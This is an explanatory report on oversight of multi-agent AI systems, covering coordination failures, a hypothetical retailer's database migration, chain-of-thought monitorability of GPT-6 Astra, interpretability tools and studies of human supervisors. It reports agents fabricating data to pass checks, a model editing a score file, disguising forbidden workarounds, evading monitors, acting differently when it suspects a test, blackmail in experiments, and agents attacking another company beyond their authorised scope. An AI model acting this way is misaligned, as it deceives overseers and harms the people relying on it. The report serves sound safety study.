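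Teams did well on financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third can study its operations. Making an object in the game Minecraft, however, is a sequence of steps that depend on each other. A single agent built a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, had a second check the inventory that every agent could already see, and left all the necessary work to a third.

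The retailer's migration includes both kinds of work. Ten workers can move separate groups of accounts at the same time, but one agent should probably design the new database, because each design choice affects the next.

The most reliable finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of the tasks. More tasks will pass that threshold as models improve, so companies should periodically test whether one agent could now do the job. One agent would also be easier to supervise. Single agents needed 7.2 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for centralised teams, so an operator supervising a team has almost four times as many turns to read.

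On web research, strong workers under a weak lead model did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models. A smaller lead model that engineers have tested more thoroughly might therefore be good enough for some jobs. But with OpenAI's and Google's models, centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models did worse than teams of only strong ones.

### What the 17-fold error figure measures

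Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 times in decentralised ones and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that the agents produced. They are not counts of wrong answers, so they are weaker evidence for a central coordinator than they may seem.

Single agents failed on 53.4 percent of tasks, so no team could have failed 17 times as often. Independent teams failed on 63.0 percent, about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams failed on 53.7 percent and decentralised teams on 52.3 percent, both close to the single-agent rate. Once the researchers had allowed for other factors, the error-growth figure on its own no longer predicted success.

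The independent teams are also a weak comparison, because nobody checked or compared their answers. A simple vote among the agents might have removed some errors without a lead model. The results show that some form of checking helps, but not that a lead model has to do it.

### Common failures in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail what goes wrong. Six experts studied records from seven systems and identified 14 types of failure, which they grouped into three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. A language model then helped label a larger set of 1,642 records. The systems failed on 41 to 86.7 percent of tasks. The table lists seven of the types, with each type's share of all failures and an example of how it might affect the retailer.

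| Failure | Share | Example in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task's instructions | 11.8% | A worker merges accounts it was told to keep separate |
| Approving a wrong result | 9.1% | The lead model accepts accounts without addresses |
| Drifting from the task | 7.4% | A worker starts rewriting product descriptions |
| Not asking about unclear instructions | 6.8% | A worker guesses which of two addresses is current |
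| Stopping too early | 6.2% | The lead model declares success with one group unmoved |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The lead model overlooks a worker's warning |
| Withholding information | 0.8% | A worker doesn't mention the accounts it skipped |

Agents rarely withheld information in these records, but disobeyed instructions and bad checks were common. An operator with limited time should therefore focus on the agents' instructions and the final test. Cemri and colleagues also improved some results by adding checks. These frequencies are dated because the systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o.

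Bad checking is still a problem with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same failure types to investigations by AI agents. With Gemini-3-Flash, an agent approved a wrong result in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. The figures were 83 and 43 percent for Kimi-K2, and 94 and 50 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap between failed and successful runs is true by definition, since a run that approves a wrong final answer has failed. Wrong approvals are also a poor signal for stopping a run, because stopping every GPT-OSS-120B run that contained one would stop half of the successful runs.

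The systems that Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace, but agents from different companies may each hold information that the others can't see. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that this makes some known failures worse, including a lead model not asking for clarification, and adds failures missing from the older list, such as a team never discovering that one of its agents has a useful ability. Some teams also choose their own structure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) notes that training such teams can produce a different structure each time, so an operator who has learned which agent reports to which may have to relearn it after retraining.

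### One place to check, one place to go wrong

A lead model gives the operator one place to read every brief and stop new work. It can also catch the workers' mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this simply, assuming that workers make independent errors and the lead model catches a fixed share of them.

Suppose each of the ten workers has a 2 percent chance of making a serious error. Without checks, the chance that at least one error reaches the result is 18.3 percent. If the lead model catches three out of four errors, the chance falls to 4.9 percent.

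But the lead model can also misinterpret the goal. Suppose the retailer wants to merge duplicate accounts, and the lead model takes this to include the accounts of any two people at the same address. It then gives all ten workers the wrong instruction and approves the result, because it checks their reports against the same misinterpretation. If this happens in 3 percent of jobs, the total chance of failure is 7.7 percent, and better checking of the workers can never bring it below 3 percent.

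*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured how errors spread through teams of agents with different team structures. Errors reached most of the team quickly when messages passed through a hub, and spread more slowly in decentralised teams. In the paper's model, an error starts to spread when agents pick it up from each other faster than they drop it, and more connections between agents make this more likely.

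This result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that centralised teams contain errors better. The difference probably depends on where an error starts and whether the lead model checks what it passes on. A worker's error has to get past the lead model before it affects other workers, while the lead model's own error can reach every worker in the next round of briefs.

Agents can mislead each other even without a lead model, so removing it doesn't solve the problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, agents that criticised each other's answers persuaded the minority to abandon a view that deserved more weight. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found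 real evidence.

A better solution is to keep the lead model but have something else check its understanding of the goal. The checker should receive the operator's original request, because it would otherwise inherit the lead model's misreading. In the migration, a person could compare the ten briefs with the request in a few minutes and would have a good chance of noticing that "duplicate" had come to mean "same address".

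### Stopping a half-finished migration

Suppose nobody noticed. The team moves 100,000 accounts an hour, so the job takes ten hours. For each account, a worker copies the data to the new database, checks the copy and deletes the original. The retailer's website uses the old database until the lead model switches it over at the end. After six hours, the operator sees a strange merger and stops everything.

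The website can now find only 400,000 of the million accounts. It worked for every customer before the migration started, and would have worked for most of them if the migration had finished, despite the wrongly merged accounts. So halting the migration has left the retailer worse off, at least for now, than never starting it or letting it finish would have. The operator has four difficult options.

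**Stopping and waiting** prevents further damage but leaves 600,000 customers unable to log in. The operator has to withdraw the workers' access to the database as well as stop the lead model, because the workers still have their briefs and may carry on without it. If there is time, it is better to let each worker finish its current batch first.

Undoing the migration by copying 600,000 accounts back would take six hours at the same speed, while finishing it would take four. Copying also wouldn't separate customers whose accounts the workers have merged. Restoring a backup from before the migration would separate them, but it would erase any changes that other customers have made since. Some actions, such as emailing customers that their account has moved, can't be undone at all.

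A checkpoint is a saved record of the work so far that lets a job resume after a stop. If the workers move accounts in batches of 1,000 and record each finished batch, a sudden stop leaves at most ten batches, or 10,000 accounts, in doubt. Repeating those batches is safe only if doing a step twice has the same effect as doing it once. Copying a balance of £50 twice still leaves £50, but if the migration also adds a £5 gift to each account, repeating the batches could give away up to £50,000 extra.

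The checkpoint also has to include the rules the lead model was following, because the model might interpret "duplicate" differently after a restart. But in this case the rule itself was wrong, so the operator needs either a checkpoint from before the first wrong merge or a record of all merges so that someone can reverse them.

Moving the remaining 400,000 accounts by hand would take more than 6,600 hours at one minute per account. A realistic fallback is to have an ordinary program move them by fixed rules and hand the unclear cases to people. Those people need the list of finished batches and the rules used to move them. The lead model's summary is a poor substitute because it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the problem.

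The retailer could have avoided most of this by changing the order of the work. The team could copy all the accounts without deleting anything, check the copies, and then switch the website over in one step after a person approves it. Until then, the old database still works and the operator can stop the job at any time. In terms of the Simplex architecture, every state before the switch is recoverable. The retailer would have to store everything twice for a while and copy over any changes customers make in the meantime, but these are minor drawbacks compared with the benefit of being able to stop safely.

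### The ten criteria for orchestration

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes a general set of rules for systems like this. The rules centre on a control plane, a layer of software that every message between agents must pass through. It checks each message, enforces the company's rules and keeps a record. The table lists the ten criteria and what each might require of the retailer.

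| Criterion | Possible requirement in the migration |
|---|---|
| 1. Human governance | A person approves the switch to the new database |
| 2. Policy-enforced operation | A fixed rule blocks the deletion of originals |
| 3. Interoperable modularity | Engineers can test or replace each worker separately |
| 4. Semantic communication integrity | All reports use the same fields and units |
| 5. Symbolic–subsymbolic integration | Written rules check what the models produce |
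| 6. Epistemic prudence | Unclear cases go to a person |
| 7. Incremental knowledge evolution | Engineers try out each change of rules and can reverse it |
| 8. Transparency and explainability | Each decision comes with evidence and a level of uncertainty |
| 9. Immutable provenance and observability | Nobody can secretly change the records |
| 10. Lifecycle accountability | The company knows which version of each model and rule was in use |

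The paper illustrates the criteria with invented examples, mostly from hospitals, and reports no tests of them. Kang and colleagues leave case studies to future work, along with adapting the framework to language models that direct other agents. Cheng and colleagues' framework, which calls for fallbacks and the ability to reverse changes, is also untested. They describe their email agent as an illustration rather than an evaluation.

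Some of the ten demands have been tested separately elsewhere. Fixed limits on what an AI system may do have the best support, from the cooling controllers and the Simplex experiments. A computer could enforce a rule against deleting originals just as easily, but a rule against merging the wrong customers would be much harder to enforce because someone would first have to define which customers should not be merged.

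The evidence on whether AI agents can recognise their own uncertainty is mixed. Even the best agents in the 2021 power-grid competition often failed without first giving a valid warning. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a more promising method, KnowNo, in which a robot's planner asks for help when its measured uncertainty is too high. This provides a statistical guarantee of how often the robot succeeds, but a lead model that confidently misreads "duplicate" wouldn't ask for help.

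Strict message formats can prevent misunderstandings, such as one hospital program recording a dose in milligrams and another in micrograms. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed checks at each handoff, such as whether a report contains every required field and refers to the same people or objects as the previous report. The paper describes the match between its proposal and Cemri and colleagues' failure types as conceptual, and doesn't claim to have solved them all.

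Strict formats also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined the errors of one team of agents running on a small, older model. In 53 percent of its errors on a general knowledge test and 57 percent of those on a mathematics test, the team gave no final answer because an agent had used the wrong format. Newer models may well do better, but a control plane that rejects badly formatted messages still needs a rule for what to do after rejecting one.

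The records required by criterion 9 would help the retailer find every wrong merger. They wouldn't prevent any, because a tamper-proof log records decisions without checking whether they are correct.

Kang and colleagues' example of a fallback shows why testing matters. A doctor approves a change to a patient's medication, and the control plane sends the order to the pharmacy's software. If the pharmacy doesn't confirm the order in time, the control plane cuts off the pharmacy software and asks the doctor to enter the order by hand. But if the pharmacy received the order and only the confirmation was lost, the patient could get the medication twice. The messages in the proposal carry an identification number, so the pharmacy could recognise the duplicate if the doctor's manual order carries the same number.

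The proposal also doesn't specify what takes over if the control plane fails. Since every message passes through it, a failure would stop orders, laboratory results and alerts at all twelve hospitals in the paper's main example. The hospitals would need another way to exchange urgent messages, and staff who had practised using it.

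## GPT-6 Astra and the reading of a model's written reasoning

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. It reads like someone thinking aloud, so it seems to show why the model made its choice. AI companies use other models to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

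### Incomplete reasoning can still be useful

Suppose a worker agent in the retailer's database migration finds that the new database rejects accounts without an address. It writes in its reasoning that it will enter made-up addresses so that the accounts pass, and does so. It took this shortcut partly because its brief set a midnight deadline, which its reasoning doesn't mention. The reasoning is not fully faithful, because it omits part of what produced the decision. It is still monitorable, because anyone who reads it learns about the made-up addresses.

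*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) splits monitorability into legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. The worker's text would do well on both, since nobody needs to know about the deadline to repeat the shortcut. The researchers had a language model score several leading models of the time and found high monitorability. They present the method as a complement to tests with models that try to evade monitoring.

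### From planted hints to monitoring scores

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers ask the model the same questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting an answer. They then count how often the reasoning mentions the hint in cases where it changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023, and Chen and colleagues used it in 2025. Lumbroso's *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarizes the 2023 result as showing that stated reasoning can omit the features that drove the answer.

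Hints are a hard test of written reasoning because a model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out. For a long calculation, though, the model may have to write down the steps to get the right answer, so the written reasoning of a model that rarely mentions hints could still reveal a good deal about how it does more difficult work.

OpenAI's later work on monitorability asks whether a second model, the monitor, can tell what the first one did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the three kinds of test in a suite by Guan and colleagues (2025):

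- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome tests ask the monitor to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

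The score penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In the outcome tests, it is the share of bad runs the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good runs it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of cheating runs and clears 80 percent of honest runs scores 0.72, while one that flags every run scores zero.

### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI ran these tests with three monitors, each of which could see different parts of the record.

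| Monitor | What it sees besides the task | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | The chain of thought | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions only | Answers, tool calls and their results | Higher |
| Full context | All of the above | Lower at most lengths of output |

Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than the one that saw only actions, so Astra's reasoning remains useful for monitoring. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor might have raised Sol's own scores, if a model can read its own style of reasoning more easily.

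Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning is shorter, sometimes empty, and often omits or plays down evidence a monitor needs. In three of the tests, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. An operator could therefore recover some monitorability by making the model reason for longer, but this would cost more.

That wouldn't help in two other tests. One concerned destructive actions. In the other, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but Astra's written reasoning contained what looked like an independent rationale, so a monitor that read every word would still have had trouble detecting the patient's influence.

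The wording of a model's reasoning also matters. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as necessarily deliberate concealment.

The improvement in action-only monitoring is partly real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledge a planted influence. But in one test, Astra scored higher only because it was worse than Sol at hiding a violation.

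The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much Astra can do without writing any reasoning. It rated competition maths problems by how long they take a person, and estimated the problem length at which the model solves half of them. Astra reached 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol. The figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. A large increase would still be a problem for monitoring, because a monitor can't read steps that the model never writes.

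AISI also found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, up from 48 percent for Sol. Observers have less reason to trust written reasoning when a model has that much control over it. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which compares 12 models, finds that how this kind of control relates to monitorability depends on the instruction and the test. AISI made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

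Outside customers may be able to read less of Astra's reasoning than OpenAI can. AISI could generally understand the raw reasoning, although it was compressed and contained more unclear phrases than before. But the ordinary user interface provides summaries, and up to 80 percent of them were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. A company that planned to supervise a coordinator by reading these summaries would need to check that it was receiving them.

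### Monitoring as an additional layer

OpenAI considers the main protection against misbehaviour to be alignment, which means getting the model itself to behave as intended. It describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection and a source of information about what its models do. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors in adversarial tests.

OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's internal work with tools, including training runs and evaluations, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop a job. It has added similar monitoring for customers' use of tools. In July 2026, OpenAI agents acted outside their authorised scope and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week passed before OpenAI identified the agents as its own. Monitoring provides control only if an alert reaches someone while the agents are still running.

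OpenAI's case for releasing a less monitorable model is that Astra behaves better. In simulations based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. The monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The monitor would have to catch Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's, and many of the offences, such as deleting data without permission, are visible in the model's actions.

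A bigger doubt is whether Astra behaves as well outside tests. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI left out tasks where either model had shown this awareness. But this check only removes tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less than Sol does.

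OpenAI says it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour if the decline continues in future models. It promises not to accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It doesn't give a figure for that limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

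The strongest reason to keep a model's reasoning readable is that its actions alone often don't reveal its intentions. If a model does badly on a safety test, for example, its answers may not show whether it lacked the ability or deliberately held back.

Training can destroy this evidence. In reinforcement learning, language models often learn from an automated grader's scores. If the grader reads the worker agent's reasoning and deducts points whenever it mentions made-up addresses, the agent can improve its score either by no longer making up addresses or by no longer writing about them. In the second case, the retailer still gets false addresses and the monitor loses its best clue. Developers can avoid this incentive by hiding the reasoning from graders and scoring only the answers and actions, but then they can't correct bad reasoning directly.

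Hiding a model's reasoning from graders is a sensible precaution, but Astra's case suggests it isn't enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet its monitorability still fell. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already listed the effects of direct and indirect training pressure as an open question. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, Jakub Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers co-wrote that paper, which called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

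Training can also make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that these gains depend heavily on the training data and don't come from the model relying more on what it writes. The written reasoning can therefore become more useful to a monitor without playing a larger part in producing the answer.

A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning people can read, because some designs do more of it in numbers that never become words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concerns about looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers several times. The experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take the technique further, until nobody can read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for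 an industry-wide standard. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The case for a standard holds even if OpenAI is right, because a company that keeps its models readable could lose business to rivals with faster or cheaper ones.

### Readable text is not the reasoning itself

The main objection to reading a model's written reasoning is that the model computes its answer inside the network, and the text is only one of the network's outputs. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention an earlier study in which a language model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it got the result. People also invent explanations for their own behaviour without realising it.

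The objection is correct, but it mainly limits what an operator can conclude from a clean record. Suppose a model cheats in 1 percent of runs, and its reasoning reveals 60 percent of the cheating and never raises a false alarm. A run with an admission certainly involved cheating, and a run without one still has a 0.4 percent chance of having involved it. If the reasoning reveals only 20 percent of the cheating, an admission is still conclusive, but the chance of cheating in a run without one rises to 0.8 percent. The operator then learns almost nothing from a clean record, because that chance is close to the original 1 percent.

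The same caution applies to OpenAI's statement that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding its reasoning in ordinary text. The forum post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that OpenAI hasn't justified its confidence that Astra can't do this.

### Reading the model's internal activity

One partial substitute is to look inside the network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool called the Jacobian lens and used it on Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, h. The lens estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer, now and later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the team averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

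J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying the model's current numbers by J_ℓ and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words the model is disposed to output, whether or not it ever outputs them.

In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. The pattern therefore helped produce the answer, which nobody could establish by reading a chain of thought.

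The lens has also revealed problems that matter for oversight. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 when the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with being tested. It still refused in the large majority of those runs, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test. But the experiment shows that a good result is weaker evidence than it appears when the model suspects a test.

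The lens gives a very incomplete view of the model's reasoning. It identifies only concepts that match a single token, which is a word or part of one. The patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might not involve those patterns at all.

A list of words can also be ambiguous. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" both in a model that its developers had trained to sabotage code and in one that had correctly recognised fabricated search results. An alarm triggered by these words would flag both models.

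Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whom Anthropic invited to comment, call the work an important step towards understanding language models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. Most companies that rent a model from a supplier can't use the lens themselves, because it requires access to the model's internals. They would have to rely on the supplier to run it and report the results.

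### Testing a record by changing the task

Lumbroso proposes a method that doesn't require access to the network. For each important decision, an agent records the options, its choice, the reason, its confidence, and what would have changed its mind. A separate reader, who sees only this record, predicts how a change to the task would affect the choice. The same model then does the original task and the changed task in two new runs, without seeing the record, and the tester compares the results with the prediction.

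In Lumbroso's example, an agent chooses how users will log in to a mobile app. It prefers option A, which checks the app's access passes without contacting a central list of sessions, to option C, in which a server checks every request. It writes that it would switch to C if security reviewers wanted a cancelled login to stop working at the next request.

| Change to the task | Prediction from the record |
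|---|---|
| Reviewers require immediate cancellation | The agent switches to C |
| A web version joins the mobile app | The choice becomes open again |
| The team has built A's main security feature before | The agent keeps A with more confidence |
| The app gets new colours | The agent keeps A |

If the agent keeps A after the first change, its stated reason may not have influenced its choice, although it might also have adapted A. If it switches after the colour change, the record may be missing a real reason, or the agent's choices may vary at random. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate further.

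This test is a good answer to the objection that text is not the reasoning, because it checks only whether the record predicts what the model does. An agent can write a convincing reason to win approval, but the reason must also predict what the agent does after a change it didn't know about when it wrote the record. Lumbroso builds on experiments by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who altered a model's written reasoning and checked whether its answer changed.

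The proposal lacks controlled evidence. Lumbroso illustrates it mainly with his own projects and intends it for occasional audits rather than every decision. The proposed audit would miss most rare failures. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand runs, 20 repeat runs have only about a 2 percent chance of showing it.

A simple version of this test is to change a doubtful sensor's reading and see whether a warehouse plan changes. The database migration would be harder to test, because the lead model's later decisions depend on hours of messages from its workers. The retailer would need to save those messages and the original instructions, and would need access to the same version of the model, which its supplier may have replaced by then.

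## Studies of people who supervise AI agents

A record of an agent's reasoning protects people only if someone notices the problem in it and acts. Most older research on this kind of supervision concerned autopilots, alarms and factory controls. Several studies from 2026 examine people who supervise language-model agents. Most of the people studied are programmers, partly because researchers can easily check whether a program works.

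### How trust can be wrong

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the terms misuse, for relying on automation too much, and disuse, for relying on it too little. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues write in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that both are common. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a malfunctioning navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the controllers' benefit.

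Parasuraman and Riley also use the word "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without considering how this affects the people who remain. A company abuses automation in this sense if it buys a coordinator that changes 1,200 routes an hour and leaves one supervisor to approve every change.

Besides calibration, Lee and See distinguish resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. The table shows how a warehouse supervisor could fail on each.

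| Term | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Calibration | The supervisor expects 99 percent of plans to be right, but only 90 percent are |
| Resolution | When an aisle closes, the share of right plans falls from 99 to 70 percent, but the supervisor's trust barely changes |
| Functional specificity | The coordinator plans routes well and battery charging badly, but the supervisor trusts both equally |
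| Temporal specificity | An update makes the plans worse on Monday, but the supervisor's trust doesn't fall until Friday |

A supervisor's expectations can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. If the aisle is closed one day in seven, about 95 percent of all plans are right. A supervisor who every day expects 95 percent of plans to be right is correct on average over the week, but trusts the plans far too much on the day the aisle is closed.

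Even a supervisor with excellent resolution knows only how often plans are wrong under given conditions. To improve on the coordinator, the supervisor must also identify which plans are wrong and replace them with better ones.

### When review does more harm than good

Suppose an overseer rejects 40 percent of wrong plans and 5 percent of right ones. A substitute plan replaces each rejected one and is right 80 percent of the time. The table compares a coordinator that gets 50 plans in 1,000 wrong with one that gets 10 wrong.

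| Per 1,000 plans | 50 wrong | 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans rejected | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong plans repaired | 16 | 3.2 |
| Right plans rejected | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| Right plans spoiled | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Wrong plans after review | 43.5 | 16.7 |

The same overseer removes 6.5 errors in the first case and adds 6.7 in the second, and breaks even when about 30 plans in 1,000 are wrong. An overseer whose skill stays the same might therefore be useful when the coordinator is new but do harm after a few updates.

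Better detection wouldn't solve this, because an overseer who caught all 10 wrong plans would repair 8 and still spoil 9.9 correct ones. A better substitute would help much more. If it were right 95 percent of the time, the original overseer would repair 3.8 plans and spoil about 2.5. A good fallback therefore matters in routine operation too, since it determines whether review is worth having.

Parasuraman and Riley found that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Most of the alarm's warnings are then false, and people stop responding to them.

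The example treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If the coordinator's errors can injure someone and the overseer's only delay a delivery, repairing 3.2 plans could justify spoiling 9.9. The basic problem also appears in real experiments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

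To do this calculation for its own staff, a company would need to know how many errors its overseers catch, and asking the overseers is a poor way to find out.

### Confident programmers who missed the error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills write small pieces of software with an AI coding agent. Each person did six tasks:

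- In two tasks, the agent's code was correct.
- In two, the code had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem.
- In two, the error was silent. The code passed the checks but broke one of the requirements.

The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants still fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

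In the first round, participants' average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent error and 4.12 when they hadn't. The share of errors they fixed ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest. Confidence hardly changed while the quality of the work varied a great deal, which is close to what Lee and See call poor resolution.

Most participants did make an effort. The table shows how far they got.

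| Stage | Silent errors |
|---|---|
| All cases | 71 |
| At least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| A check aimed at a particular requirement | 40 |
| A result that could expose the error | 35 |
| Participant recognised the error | 30 |
| Participant fixed the error | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors without a targeted check.

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

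In 23 of the 43 missed cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement may check its work against the same misunderstanding, as the lead model did in the database migration.

Activity was also a poor sign of good supervision. Participants were not typing for 62 percent of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent error, compared with 43 percent on tasks where they missed it. They also spent longer on the tasks where they fixed it (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. A company that judged its reviewers by clicks and keystrokes might reward the wrong people. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish good supervision from bad either.

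Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. The sixteen people who caught one silent error and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding an error may have made them feel more thorough.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

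Real supervision could be better or worse than it was in this study. Four of the six tasks contained an error, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than a reliable agent would. But participants had little to lose, and one said the tasks felt low stakes.

Professionals describe similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company as the researchers. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers also supervised agents by setting limits in advance, planning with them, watching them work, and reviewing the results. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This is sensible when mistakes are easy to reverse, but it would not have suited the retailer's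 migration.

### A clearer display and the same errors missed

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, giving people better information, in three studies of Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI agent uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and could watch or step in. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The result was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Participants had a full record of the agent's steps but found it long and repetitive.

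The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain part of the difference.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still contain a wrong step, so reading a description of the plan may reassure overseers without helping them find the mistake.

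For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

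Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the old one. Based on the averages in the paper, they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgments were about right answers that people had rejected with the old display. The new display therefore didn't help participants catch more errors overall, and it made them more confident about the errors they missed.

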